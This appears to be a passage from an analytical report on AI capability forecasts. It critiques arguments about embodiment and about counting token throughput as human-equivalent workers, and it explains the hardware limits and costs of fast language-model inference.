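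In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks ranging from typing to perception and memory and found that people handle the information that decides the outcome at about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate for typing depends on how many characters a person produces each second and how hard those characters are to predict. How hard the person presses a key doesn't count, because only the choice of key changes the text.

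LeCun's 2024 figure for the eyes is 160 million bits a second, 16 million times Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second. At the lower rate, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to 72 million bytes. The child may have learned much more than that, because the lower rate describes how quickly people settle the outcome of a task, and a child may store a great deal that no task calls on. But the gap between the two rates is so wide that the amount of input alone can't tell us much about competence.

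The byte comparison also extrapolates from throughput, because it multiplies a data rate by a length of time and treats the total as a measure of understanding, much as other forecasts do with a model's tokens. A house cat also takes in an enormous amount of visual data in four years, but it never learns to talk. People blind from birth receive almost no visual data and grow up generally intelligent. Because they still have touch, hearing and movement, their example is evidence against the importance of visual data, not against the value of a body.

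Even if bytes were the right measure, they would be an argument for cameras rather than robots. LeCun himself estimates that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, so anyone could collect a childhood's worth of footage without building a robot.

Ordinary video doesn't record what the viewer did. LeCun wants AI to learn a world model, which he defined at Brown University (2026) as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A system with such a model can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Infants seem to deliberately collect the data needed to learn one. LeCun describes babies of about eight months who drop toy after toy from a high chair and watch each one fall, and who are fascinated when a helium balloon doesn't.

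The data claim is better when it concerns the kind of data rather than the amount. A body lets a learner choose an action, see the result and correct its expectations. But LeCun and Manyika also discuss astronomy, in which people learned to predict the motion of the planets without being able to move them. LeCun also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. So he thinks text is not enough, but he does not claim that a physical body is necessary.

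### Moravec's paradox and physical work

The access claim doesn't depend on a theory of meaning or learning. A language model can explain how to load a dishwasher but can't load one. If a robot body let it do so, that would count as transforming its capability, even if its reasoning stayed the same. A body could also ease one of the limits on faster models. A system that can run its own laboratory experiments doesn't have to wait for a technician, although the chemical reactions still take just as long.

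The main obstacle is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it's fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has built these skills so deeply into the brain that people don't notice using them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and he thought people find it hard because they aren't very good at it.

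LeCun gives everyday examples. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher within minutes of learning how. He was still making the argument in 2026, citing the absence of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. The 20 hours don't include the teenager's 17 years of practice at seeing and moving. LeCun would agree, since he thinks this earlier experience is what machines lack.

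Moravec's paradox counts against the necessity claim, because machines do well at chess and integrals without any physical skill. It also suggests that much human work is still closed to AI, so the potential gain from access is large, but it means that a body alone gives very little of that access. A model that can pass a bar exam can't necessarily judge how hard to grip a wet glass, even when it is connected to a robot hand.

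A robot body would add to what a model can do in work that depends on manual skill. Someone who has never tied a surgical knot can't tie one well from spoken instructions, however good they are, so a model that advises a surgeon still depends on the surgeon's ability. In many other jobs, models can already do physical work through people, for example by telling a mechanic which bolt to loosen, and the only gain from a robot would be lower cost.

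### Who acts on these views

China has committed to embodied AI more openly than any other country. Hannas and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trace the policy to May 2023, when Beijing's city government named embodied intelligence as one of several new paths to general AI. The national government first included embodied intelligence in its annual work report in March 2025, and the Communist Party's Central Committee listed it among the technologies to accelerate that October. A plan Beijing published in February 2025 aims for about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

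Several leading Chinese scientists support the necessity claim or something close to it. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably. The roboticists Lu Cewu and Wang He say that large models' lack of physical interaction has become a bottleneck to reaching AGI. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist, is closer to the access claim, saying that a language model can serve as a robot's brain and can truly interact with its surroundings only in a physical system.

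Hannas and colleagues see a broad consensus in these statements, but they chose the statements as a sample of views on embodiment, so we can't tell from them how many Chinese researchers disagree. "Embodiment" also covers more in China than it usually does elsewhere, including virtual agents. Hannas and colleagues count a "large social simulator" in Wuhan as an example. They also warn that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI" and that outsiders can't easily tell how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots.

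Much of China's investment in robots would make sense even if only the access claim were true and robots never made AI systems smarter. MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, cites a growing labour shortage, rising wages and the wish to keep whole industries inside the country as reasons for it. It lists economic growth and military power among the benefits that policymakers expect, and AGI only as a possibility. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, likewise say that robots might help with a sluggish economy and an ageing population, and they treat a lead in the race to AGI as a further advantage.

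In September 2025 Elon Musk wrote that Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing, would account for about 80 percent of Tesla's value. It could be worth that much simply by doing physical work, even if its AI learned most of what it knows from text and video.

LeCun has staked a company on the data claim. He left Meta after it concentrated on catching up with its rivals in language models, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which The Next Web reports raised $1 billion in its first funding round. AMI builds world models, which he expects to be used first to control factories, engines and other complex systems. He says its video models can already tell when a video shows something physically impossible. They learned to do that by watching, so if AMI succeeds with this approach, it will be evidence that text was too narrow a source, and also that a model doesn't need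 a body to learn much of what it was missing.

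## The case against extrapolating from token throughput

Sceptics of the argument for speed point out that a token count measures how much a model writes, regardless of quality. A model that made a mistake in the third line of a proof produces tokens at the same rate as one that is about to finish it. Forecasters nevertheless turn token counts into claims about ability in two ways. Some compare a model's serial speed with the speed of human thought and conclude that the model thinks many times faster than a person. Others convert a company's daily output of tokens into human-equivalent workers. Both methods need a stable conversion rate between a model's tokens and human thought, which nobody has found.

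### Does a calculator think faster than GPT-4?

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil argued that a model does nothing useful in one tick of a chip's clock, and that a large model of the time needed some 20 milliseconds to produce a single token. He was responding to the crude claim that AI thinks ten million times faster than the brain because a graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses fire at most about 100 times a second.

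In the discussion below the essay, Erdil extended the objection to tokens, which a program can produce very quickly by picking them at random. GPT-3.5 generated each token faster than GPT-4, but Erdil thought it fair to say that GPT-4 thought faster on any reasonably difficult task. He argued that if output rate determined speed of thought, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4.

By his own numbers, a machine's speed advantage over a person varies so much by task that no single ratio describes how much faster it "thinks". He estimated that a language model wrote about 20 times faster than a person could type. A computer multiplies 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster than a person does.

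One commenter answered that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, easily a hundred times what a developer writes. A model that never slept would write some 150 million lines a year. The commenter set quality aside and conceded that models could mostly produce boilerplate, the routine code that nearly every project needs. That concession is out of date because models have become much better programmers. But lines per hour is still a bad measure, because a developer who fixes a fault by deleting ten lines does useful work and lowers the count.

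Another commenter replied, more convincingly, that one can compare how long two systems take on the hardest tasks that both can finish. By that test, the commenter put language models at ten to a hundred times human speed. The test supports the idea that AI can be fast, because it measures finished tasks rather than tokens, but it also means that a model can't be called faster or slower than people at research until it can do research. The commenter accepted this, and expected AI to accelerate history only once it could make the same kind of progress as people do.

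Erdil preferred to measure throughput in arithmetic operations rather than tokens. He took the usual estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 chip can do. That would be enough to run a large model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so by this measure people were well ahead. He would accept that AI cognition had become faster in an important sense if the world's AI systems did many times more arithmetic than eight billion brains.

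A critic objected that the figure for the brain describes its internal activity, and that some other process might reach the same results with far less arithmetic. Erdil answered that the abilities of neural networks are closely linked to the computation they use. That is true of well-designed networks on average, but a chip that multiplies random numbers can do as much arithmetic as one that runs a good model, so counting operations, like counting tokens, doesn't measure what the computation achieves.

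How fast a model thinks compared with a person depends on the service running it. OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, or 90 times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. By OpenAI's figures, the standard service runs the same model at about 54 tokens a second, or 6.4 times human speed. Cerebras (2026), whose chips run the faster version, says the most important detail is that the model did not change. The multiple therefore reflects the hardware, and a customer can use it to estimate how long a reply will take but not which problems the model can solve.

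### Epoch AI's seven million workers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, produced the most carefully explained conversion of tokens into workers. In 2025 it asked how many "human-equivalent digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do.

Epoch made two estimates of how many tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day. The first used hardware. Epoch thought OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that makes 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second used message counts. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens, and other companies' use of OpenAI's models might add a quarter more. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a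 day.

It then needed the number of tokens in a person's working day. Thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours comes to about 240,000 tokens, and

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

Epoch didn't trust this figure, because it treats a token from GPT-5 as worth the same as a token of human thought. Its alternative used tests by METR, an organisation that times people on tasks, many of them in software, and checks which ones models can complete. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight such hours take 0.8 to 8 million, and

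19 trillion ÷ (0.8 to 8 million) ≈ 2.4 to 24 million workers

Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. Epoch calls the calculation speculative and says OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people.

The interval is wide because small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. Expanding the clipped phrases of inner speech into full sentences gives a higher rate of 4,200 words a minute, or 2.7 million tokens in a working day, which reduces the estimate from 80 million workers to 7 million. One doubtful point in the psychology of inner speech therefore changes the estimate by a factor of eleven. The lower figure equals Epoch's median only by coincidence.

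Epoch also checked its estimate of 19 trillion tokens for OpenAI against the 35 trillion a day that it said Google's models generated. But Google's figure was for tokens processed, which probably included prompts. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) assumes eight input tokens for every output token in Google's traffic. At that ratio, Google's models wrote about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion tokens, a fifth of the estimate for OpenAI. Google's models may have generated less than OpenAI's, but the Google figure doesn't confirm the 19 trillion.

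Older forecasts skipped tokens and divided a developer's computing power by that of a brain. With 10²⁵ operations a day for OpenAI and 10¹⁵ a second for a brain,

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 workers

Epoch rounds the 116,000 to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, which doesn't follow from its figures. Seven million is about 60 times 116,000, and 80 million is about 690 times. The brain-based calculation also assumes 24 hours of work a day, while the other two assume eight. On an eight-hour day, the same chips would supply about 350,000 workers, and 7 million would be only 20 times as many. The mistake doesn't affect the 7 million, but it makes the methods' results look further apart than they are.

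### How many tokens make a working day

Others have used company spending to set the same assumption. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) compare the token cost of tasks at their research firm, SemiAnalysis, with what the same work would have cost in salaries. They put the average price of Claude Opus 4.7 for agent work at $0.99 per million tokens. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated from their examples that eight hours of an analyst's work cost $7 to $30 in tokens, which at that price is roughly 7 to 30 million tokens.

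The comment replied to a post about how much electricity AI might need. The post had assumed that a day's work takes 40 million to 1.3 billion tokens. Its author accepted the correction and cut the central estimate from about 140 million tokens to about 10 million.

| Basis for the assumption | Tokens per working day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
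| GPT-5 on METR's tasks (Epoch AI) | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Spending on analysts' tasks (forum comment) | 7 to 30 million | 0.6 to 2.7 million |
| First version of the electricity post | 40 to 1,300 million | 15,000 to 475,000 |

The highest assumption is about 5,400 times the lowest. Part of that range reflects uncertainty about how hard a day's work is, and the electricity post allowed for long, difficult projects that need a lot of checking and many restarts. Another part comes from counting different things. Epoch's 19 trillion are tokens that models wrote. Nishball and colleagues report that their coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and that more than 90 percent of the input is text the system has already processed and stored, which is why the average price is so low.

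If the analysts' tasks had the same ratio, their 7 to 30 million tokens would include only about 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens, less than Epoch allows for a day of human thought. Dividing the 19 trillion by output tokens alone would give 190 to 820 million workers, compared with 0.6 to 2.7 million in the table. The choice of which tokens to count therefore changes the number of workers three-hundredfold, even though the tasks and the bill stay the same.

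SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens a month per employee, or about 167 million a day. If one worker is equivalent to 240,000 tokens a day, each employee has some 690 digital colleagues. Counting only output tokens, at a ratio of 300 input tokens to one output token, reduces that to about two. The firm values its agents highly and spends the equivalent of 30 percent of its payroll on them, so it may well get the work of several people from each employee, but the token total doesn't show how many.

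### Counting workers for the whole world

Epoch AI has also estimated how many tokens the world could produce. Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model at the time. For each kind of request, it calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data while giving every user at least 35 tokens a second. It then corrected the result using 111 measured runs of a closely related model.

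Epoch gave its answer only in tokens. The last two columns here show that answer converted at the low and high ends of Epoch's earlier estimate, 240,000 and 8 million tokens a day.

| Prompt tokens per 1,000 of output | Output tokens per second | Workers at 240,000 a day | Workers at 8 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 216 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 million |
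| 128,000 | 500 million | 180 million | 5.4 million |

The same chips running the same model supply the equivalent of either 5.4 million workers or nearly one worker for every person alive. The total is also lowest for the work likely to be most valuable. Programming agents need long prompts because they have to read large amounts of code, and processing that code leaves the chips less time to generate output.

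Epoch finds that this capacity grows about 3.4 times a year when the model and the length of requests are held fixed. A forecaster who converted it into workers would therefore see the workforce more than triple each year, even if nobody trained another model and Kimi K2.6 still couldn't do the tasks it couldn't do at the start.

Choosing a weaker model raises the token total, since a smaller network needs less computation for each token. Epoch mentions reports that some of Apple's engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which it estimates would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If 240,000 tokens a day count as one worker, switching from Claude to Kimi would raise an engineer's total from 21 workers to 104. But Kimi is an open model, and Nishball and colleagues, who use AI systems heavily, find open models noticeably worse at real office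 work.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses prices to estimate how much human work the world's chips could do. On METR's tasks, $80 of tokens did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. That was half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so half an hour on the chip counts as one hour of expert labour. The world had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, which at that rate could do the work of 8 million people at any one time, under 1 percent of a billion knowledge workers.

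As in Epoch's comparison with the brain, the hours don't match, because chips can run all day and people work eight-hour shifts. Eight million hours of work per hour is therefore what 24 million people do, or 2.4 percent of the billion. The method also counts the seller's profit as computation. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent in the first months of 2026. At a constant price per token, a rise like that halves the computing cost per dollar of sales, and the number of workers per chip should double. The calculation would still give the same result, because the price wouldn't have changed.

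caseymilkweed then projects the share forward. If inference gets ten times cheaper every year, the world's chips could replace 10 percent of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The evidence for falling costs is that the price of GPT-4-style inference dropped from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years. But that is the price of a fixed level of ability. It shows that the work GPT-4 could do became very cheap, and the projection needs cheap tokens from a model that can do all knowledge work.

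Another forum essay estimated how many copies of a future AGI one developer could run. It assumed that a person is equivalent to between 1.2 tokens a second, a typical typing speed, and 13.3, which is ten words a second. Even with the rate fixed at 13.3, its estimates for the largest training run it treated as possible by 2030 ranged from about 7,800 AGIs to 6.1 billion, a factor of about 780,000. The lower figure assumes that the cost of a token rises in proportion to training computation, and the higher one assumes that it stays at GPT-4's level.

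The essay did include a term for ability, which the simpler estimates lack. In outline,

number of workers = (tokens per day × ability per token) ÷ human tokens per day

Converting token throughput into an equivalent human workforce requires knowing a model's ability per token relative to a person's. If a model needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, that ability is 0.001 and the estimated workforce is a thousand times smaller. The essay had no measurements of this ratio and instead tested values from 1 down to 0.00001.

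### Why tokens don't add up to workers

Ability per token varies between models, so converting token counts into workers at a fixed rate is misleading. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while using 85 percent fewer output tokens. At a fixed number of tokens per worker, Opus would count as almost seven workers to Sol's one, despite doing worse on the test. OpenAI makes Sol, so the comparison isn't independent, but any model that learns to do the same work with fewer tokens would also be counted as fewer workers.

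SemiAnalysis argues that the cost of a task, not of a token, determines a model's price. Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus, but it can solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which offsets much of the difference.

The number of model tokens equivalent to one token of human thought also varies with the task. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it, so each of its tokens replaces several human ones. On a hard debugging task, the model may write a million tokens where a programmer would think 30,000. An average of the two ratios depends on how much of each task one assumes the workforce will do.

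The most serious omission is work that the model can't finish. If each independent attempt takes t tokens and succeeds with probability q, and someone can recognise a success at no cost, the tokens needed for each success average

t ÷ q

If t is 1 million, a model that succeeds half the time needs 2 million tokens, and one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs 100 million. As q approaches zero, the number of tokens needed grows without limit. Epoch says that people can do many tasks that AI systems can't do with any amount of inference, and its figure of 7 million workers covers only the tasks that AI can do. caseymilkweed's rate of half a chip-hour has the same restriction. The restriction is sensible, but it makes "worker" a misleading unit, because people in real jobs are expected to handle whatever comes up. A bookkeeper who did everything else well but couldn't recognize a fraudulent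 invoice would be a liability, and hiring more bookkeepers with the same gap wouldn't help.

Copies of a model are also less varied than people. If three people each get a question wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If copies with the same error rate always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time, whether there are three copies or 7 million. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because the system picks each token partly at random and users can give the copies different instructions. But they share the same weights, so many copies will get the same facts wrong or overlook the same steps. A large staff normally offers some protection against one person's blind spots, and counting copies as separate people assumes that protection without evidence.

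Sharing weights could also be an advantage. Epoch suggests that if millions of digital workers could learn from their work and pool what they learned, they might pick up missing skills very quickly. Each copy would then be worth more than a person who has to learn everything alone. However, this would require models that keep learning while they work, and ordinary inference does not change the weights.

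Adding up workers also assumes that they lose no efficiency by working together. In an experiment with teams of agents, Mieczkowski and colleagues found almost no gain from extra members when most of the subtasks depended on one another. Seven million workers may help greatly with 7 million separate requests but very little with one proof. Epoch admits that it ignored how fast the models run, though a few fast copies would be more useful for the proof than many slow ones with the same total output.

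The computing capacity behind the 7 million supposed workers is already in use. Much of Epoch's 19 trillion tokens consists of replies to ChatGPT users, at about 570 messages a day for each supposed worker. OpenAI would have to stop answering its customers to use all of that capacity for a research project.

### What the estimates can establish

Epoch divides the question of AI's economic effect into three parts: how many digital workers companies can deploy, how far AI is from fully substituting for people, and how quickly both are changing. Its estimate of 7 million digital workers addresses only the first. Most of the objections above don't apply to the estimate when it is read this way, because Epoch is estimating how much labour would be available if AI could do the work, without claiming that it can.

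caseymilkweed uses such a number as a ceiling. Even if models could do every office job tomorrow, there wouldn't be enough chips to replace more than a small percentage of the people who do them. This is a helpful answer to anyone who takes AI's modest economic effect so far as proof that it can't do much, since a shortage of chips would keep the effect small in either case. Epoch, by contrast, describes its method as giving at least a lower bound on AI's economic impact as models improve, because they will also do things that no person can. The two claims are compatible. One limits how many hours of human work the chips could replace, and the other concerns what the output would be worth.

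Some conclusions hold across nearly the whole range of assumptions. Epoch puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Even at the highest rate in the table above, 1,300 million tokens for a day's work, 19 trillion tokens would equal about 15,000 workers. So if a model could do an AI researcher's job, OpenAI alone could probably run more copies of it than the leading companies have human researchers, even if the estimate of tokens per day's work were off by a factor of several thousand. But the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, and Epoch concludes that an AI workforce of 7 million wouldn't cause explosive economic growth even if it could do everything people can.

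Costs are a firmer basis than headcounts because they refer to finished tasks. Epoch estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when an engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. Where a model can do the work, companies have an obvious reason to use it. The chips that trained a model can also run many copies of it, so a new skill could spread much faster than if each worker had to learn it separately.

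The same chips may be able to run fewer copies of an AI for a new ability than for an old one. Tom Davidson pointed out in 2023 that developers might first get AI to do a difficult job by letting it use an enormous amount of computation on each task. The first systems able to do a researcher's work could then be few and expensive, even if the same chips could run millions of copies for easier work. Their number would grow as inference became more efficient. A forecast that applies today's tokens per task to future abilities would miss that early period and put the number of AI researchers in the millions when the chips could run only thousands.

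## How fast a large model can be run, and at what cost

Counts of digital workers measure how much text a company's chips could produce in total. The argument for faster inference is about the speed of a single stream, which increases only if each token takes less time. At the start of 2024, a large model produced about 50 tokens a second in one stream. By August 2026, one service offered up to 750 tokens a second.

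### Why each token takes time

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply them by the numbers that represent the text so far. When the chip serves one user, fetching takes far longer than arithmetic, and this sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

To produce each token, a chip must read the model's active weights, the ones used for that token, from memory. Its speed is therefore limited by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read memory. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second. If a model uses 70 billion one-byte weights for each token, the chip needs at least 21 milliseconds to read them, so it can't produce more than 47 tokens a second in one stream. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's account, compares this kind of theoretical limit to the speed of light.

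Splitting the model over several chips shortens the fetch, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for N chips:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × bandwidth)

The first term is the time the chips spend passing messages, at one microsecond (µs) a hop. Applied to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and 140 GB of weights at two bytes each, the formula gives these speeds:

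| H100 chips | Fetching weights | Passing messages | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The single chip is hypothetical, since 140 GB wouldn't fit in one chip's 80 GB of memory. Beyond 26 chips, the extra messages take more time than the shorter fetch saves. Spending more money therefore wouldn't make this model run faster on this hardware without another technique.

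Larger models are slower, but Erdil finds that the time per token grows only with roughly the square root of the number of weights. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The version with 540 billion weights took 32 milliseconds per token and the one with 8 billion took 4, so a model with 68 times as many weights took eight times as long. Doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20 percent, because messages between chips take as long as before.

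### From 50 tokens a second to 750

Erdil's earlier figure of 50 tokens a second came from a different calculation. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he noted that an A100, the chip before the H100, needs about 4.5 microseconds to do any matrix multiplication at all, and about 100 to do one efficiently, with most of its arithmetic units busy. He assumed a model of about 100 layers, each with two multiplications that have to happen in order:

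200 multiplications × 100 µs = 20 ms per token, or 50 tokens a second

OpenAI advertises up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode, or about 1.3 milliseconds a token. If Sol also needed one forward pass per token, with 200 multiplications done one after another in each pass, each multiplication would have to take less than 7 microseconds.

The assumption that an operator will insist on using a GPU efficiently no longer holds. Even on an A100, 200 multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each would take only 0.9 milliseconds if the chips could exchange results instantly. Erdil's 50 tokens a second was therefore closer to the fastest economical speed than to the fastest possible speed. It is still near the speed of ordinary service, since standard Sol runs at about 54 tokens a second.

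Two other assumptions have weakened. Ultrafast runs on Cerebras chips, which keep the weights next to the arithmetic units, and operators can now get several tokens from one pass of a large model. But the layers still have to run in order, and signals take time to travel between chips.

OpenAI presents Ultrafast as the same model and says its engineers get "the intelligence of Sol" from it. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether the weights are identical or whether the chips store them at the same numerical precision. Cerebras tested Sol on office tasks and reports that it did equally well at both speeds. Cerebras also found that Ultrafast finished Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, in about 11 hours, against 78 for Claude Fable 5, with comparable accuracy. That result is weaker evidence about the effect of speed, because it compares two different models.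 No independent test of Ultrafast's quality backs up Cerebras's results.

In the discussion of Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on inference chips proposed speeding up models further by giving every weight its own multiplier. He estimated that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 and might run a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that this was speculative and that signals take time to cross so much silicon. The engineer thought the design was physically possible, but expected companies to earn much more from slower systems that many users share.

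### Sharing the weights among users

Processing many requests together is more efficient because a chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. In Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, sixteen matrix multiplications for a single input on an A100 take 330 microseconds of memory reading and 1.6 microseconds of arithmetic. For 256 inputs, the reading takes 350 microseconds and the arithmetic 400. Because the chip can do both at once, it completes 256 times as much work in about a fifth more time.

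By the same reasoning, an H100 with two-byte weights can process a batch of about 300 requests before arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights. Up to that size, batching would slow responses by almost nothing if the chips didn't have to communicate, but in practice a bigger batch means more data to send between them. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, also loses part of its advantage as the batch grows. If each token uses one expert in eight, a batch of 16 requests will need 88 percent of the experts on average.

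Operators therefore have to choose between serving each user quickly and serving more users cheaply. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of medical models in which the cost fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. A commenter on *What will GPT-2030 look like?* reported that one version of GPT-4 slowed from about 50 tokens a second shortly after release to 20 later. Batching more requests together could explain the slowdown, though OpenAI may have changed something else.

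Batching helps much less with long prompts. Each request has its own cache of intermediate results for all the text the model has read, and the chips must read that cache again for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, Erdil puts the cache for a prompt of 100,000 tokens at 36 GB. Once a batch contains more than about seven such requests, the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3, whose design compresses the cache, needs about a sixth as much. Programming agents have the longest prompts, so they are among the hardest users to serve both quickly and cheaply.

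### Does the k-squared trade work?

The highest speeds in Steinhardt's forecast depend on his k-squared rule, under which halving throughput, and so doubling the cost per token, should make each stream four times faster. He acknowledged that his derivation ignored latency, which he estimated at a few microseconds per layer.

Erdil's fuller model includes the fixed delay in starting each operation. On H100s with Nvidia's standard software, starting a multiplication takes about 4 microseconds and starting an exchange of results between chips takes another 6.8. With four of each in every layer, the delays add up to 43 microseconds a layer, or 3.5 milliseconds for an 80-layer model, not counting the time to fetch weights. Cutting the matrices into smaller blocks doesn't shorten these delays. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, gives an example in which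 an exchange takes 30 microseconds even if the chips share only one byte.

For each model, Erdil estimates the speed at which a seller would probably run it and the highest speed H100s could reach regardless of cost. The last column below applies the k-squared rule to the seller's speed.

| Model | Seller's likely speed (tokens/s) | Top speed at any cost | k-squared speed at twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
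| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 189 | 428 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 122 | 244 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 61 | 106 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 215 | 464 |

The rule fails for all four models. It predicts a fourfold speedup for twice the cost, but none of them can run at more than twice the seller's speed at any cost. The 25-fold speedup that Steinhardt used as an example would take GPT-4 to about 1,500 tokens a second, 14 times its maximum speed.

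These results are calculated rather than measured, although Erdil's agree fairly well with the speeds companies offered. SemiAnalysis' figures for newer Nvidia hardware are also evidence against the rule, since a tenfold gain in speed cut throughput thirtyfold. The rule should work better at low speeds, where fixed delays take up a small share of the time.

The hardware causes the failure, so chips with shorter delays can reach a much higher maximum speed. Ultrafast shows that speed-ups of more than tenfold are possible. But OpenAI achieved this by moving the model to another kind of chip, and since it hasn't published how much throughput it gave up, we can't use Ultrafast to confirm the k-squared rule either.

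### Other ways to gain speed

Speculative decoding makes a large model generate text faster, and provably leaves the probability of each possible output unchanged. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. The chance that the large model accepts a token depends on the probability each model assigned to it, and the large model replaces the first token it rejects.

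If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small one drafts g tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and g = 5, that is about 3.4 tokens per pass. If drafting takes half as long as the large model's pass, the text appears about 2.2 times faster. At this acceptance rate, even an endless draft would yield only five tokens per pass. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for Llama models, and estimates that speculative decoding would speed up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost.

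Fast memory on the chip also doesn't change the model's answers, provided the weights stay the same, but fitting the weights into it is difficult. Each chip from Groq, another maker of inference hardware, reads its memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 but holds only 230 MB, so 70 GB of weights would need about 300 chips. Erdil found that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia one. Cerebras puts 44 GB of memory on each of its plate-sized chips and passes tokens from one chip to the next. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 23 of these chips.

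Chips with limited memory may influence which models companies build. mtslive speculates in *The Sol Also Rises* that OpenAI designed Sol to fit Cerebras hardware, and that this could explain why some users found it less intelligent than Fable 5. The evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI and Cerebras signed a large deal in January 2026, and OpenAI reportedly finished the underlying training run in March. If the guess is right, Ultrafast loses no quality compared with standard Sol, but OpenAI had already given some up when it chose the model's size.

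Other methods change the model itself. A model with a quarter of the weights should run about twice as fast, but will usually be less capable. Operators can also quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Erdil estimates that going from 16 bits to 4 would raise Llama 3 70B from 83 to 122 tokens a second and cut the cost by two thirds, but he doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose. Gwern's *LLMs can be faster* also lists early exit, in which a model skips its remaining layers when a token is easy. All of these methods can be worthwhile, but anyone who uses them has to test the model's quality again.

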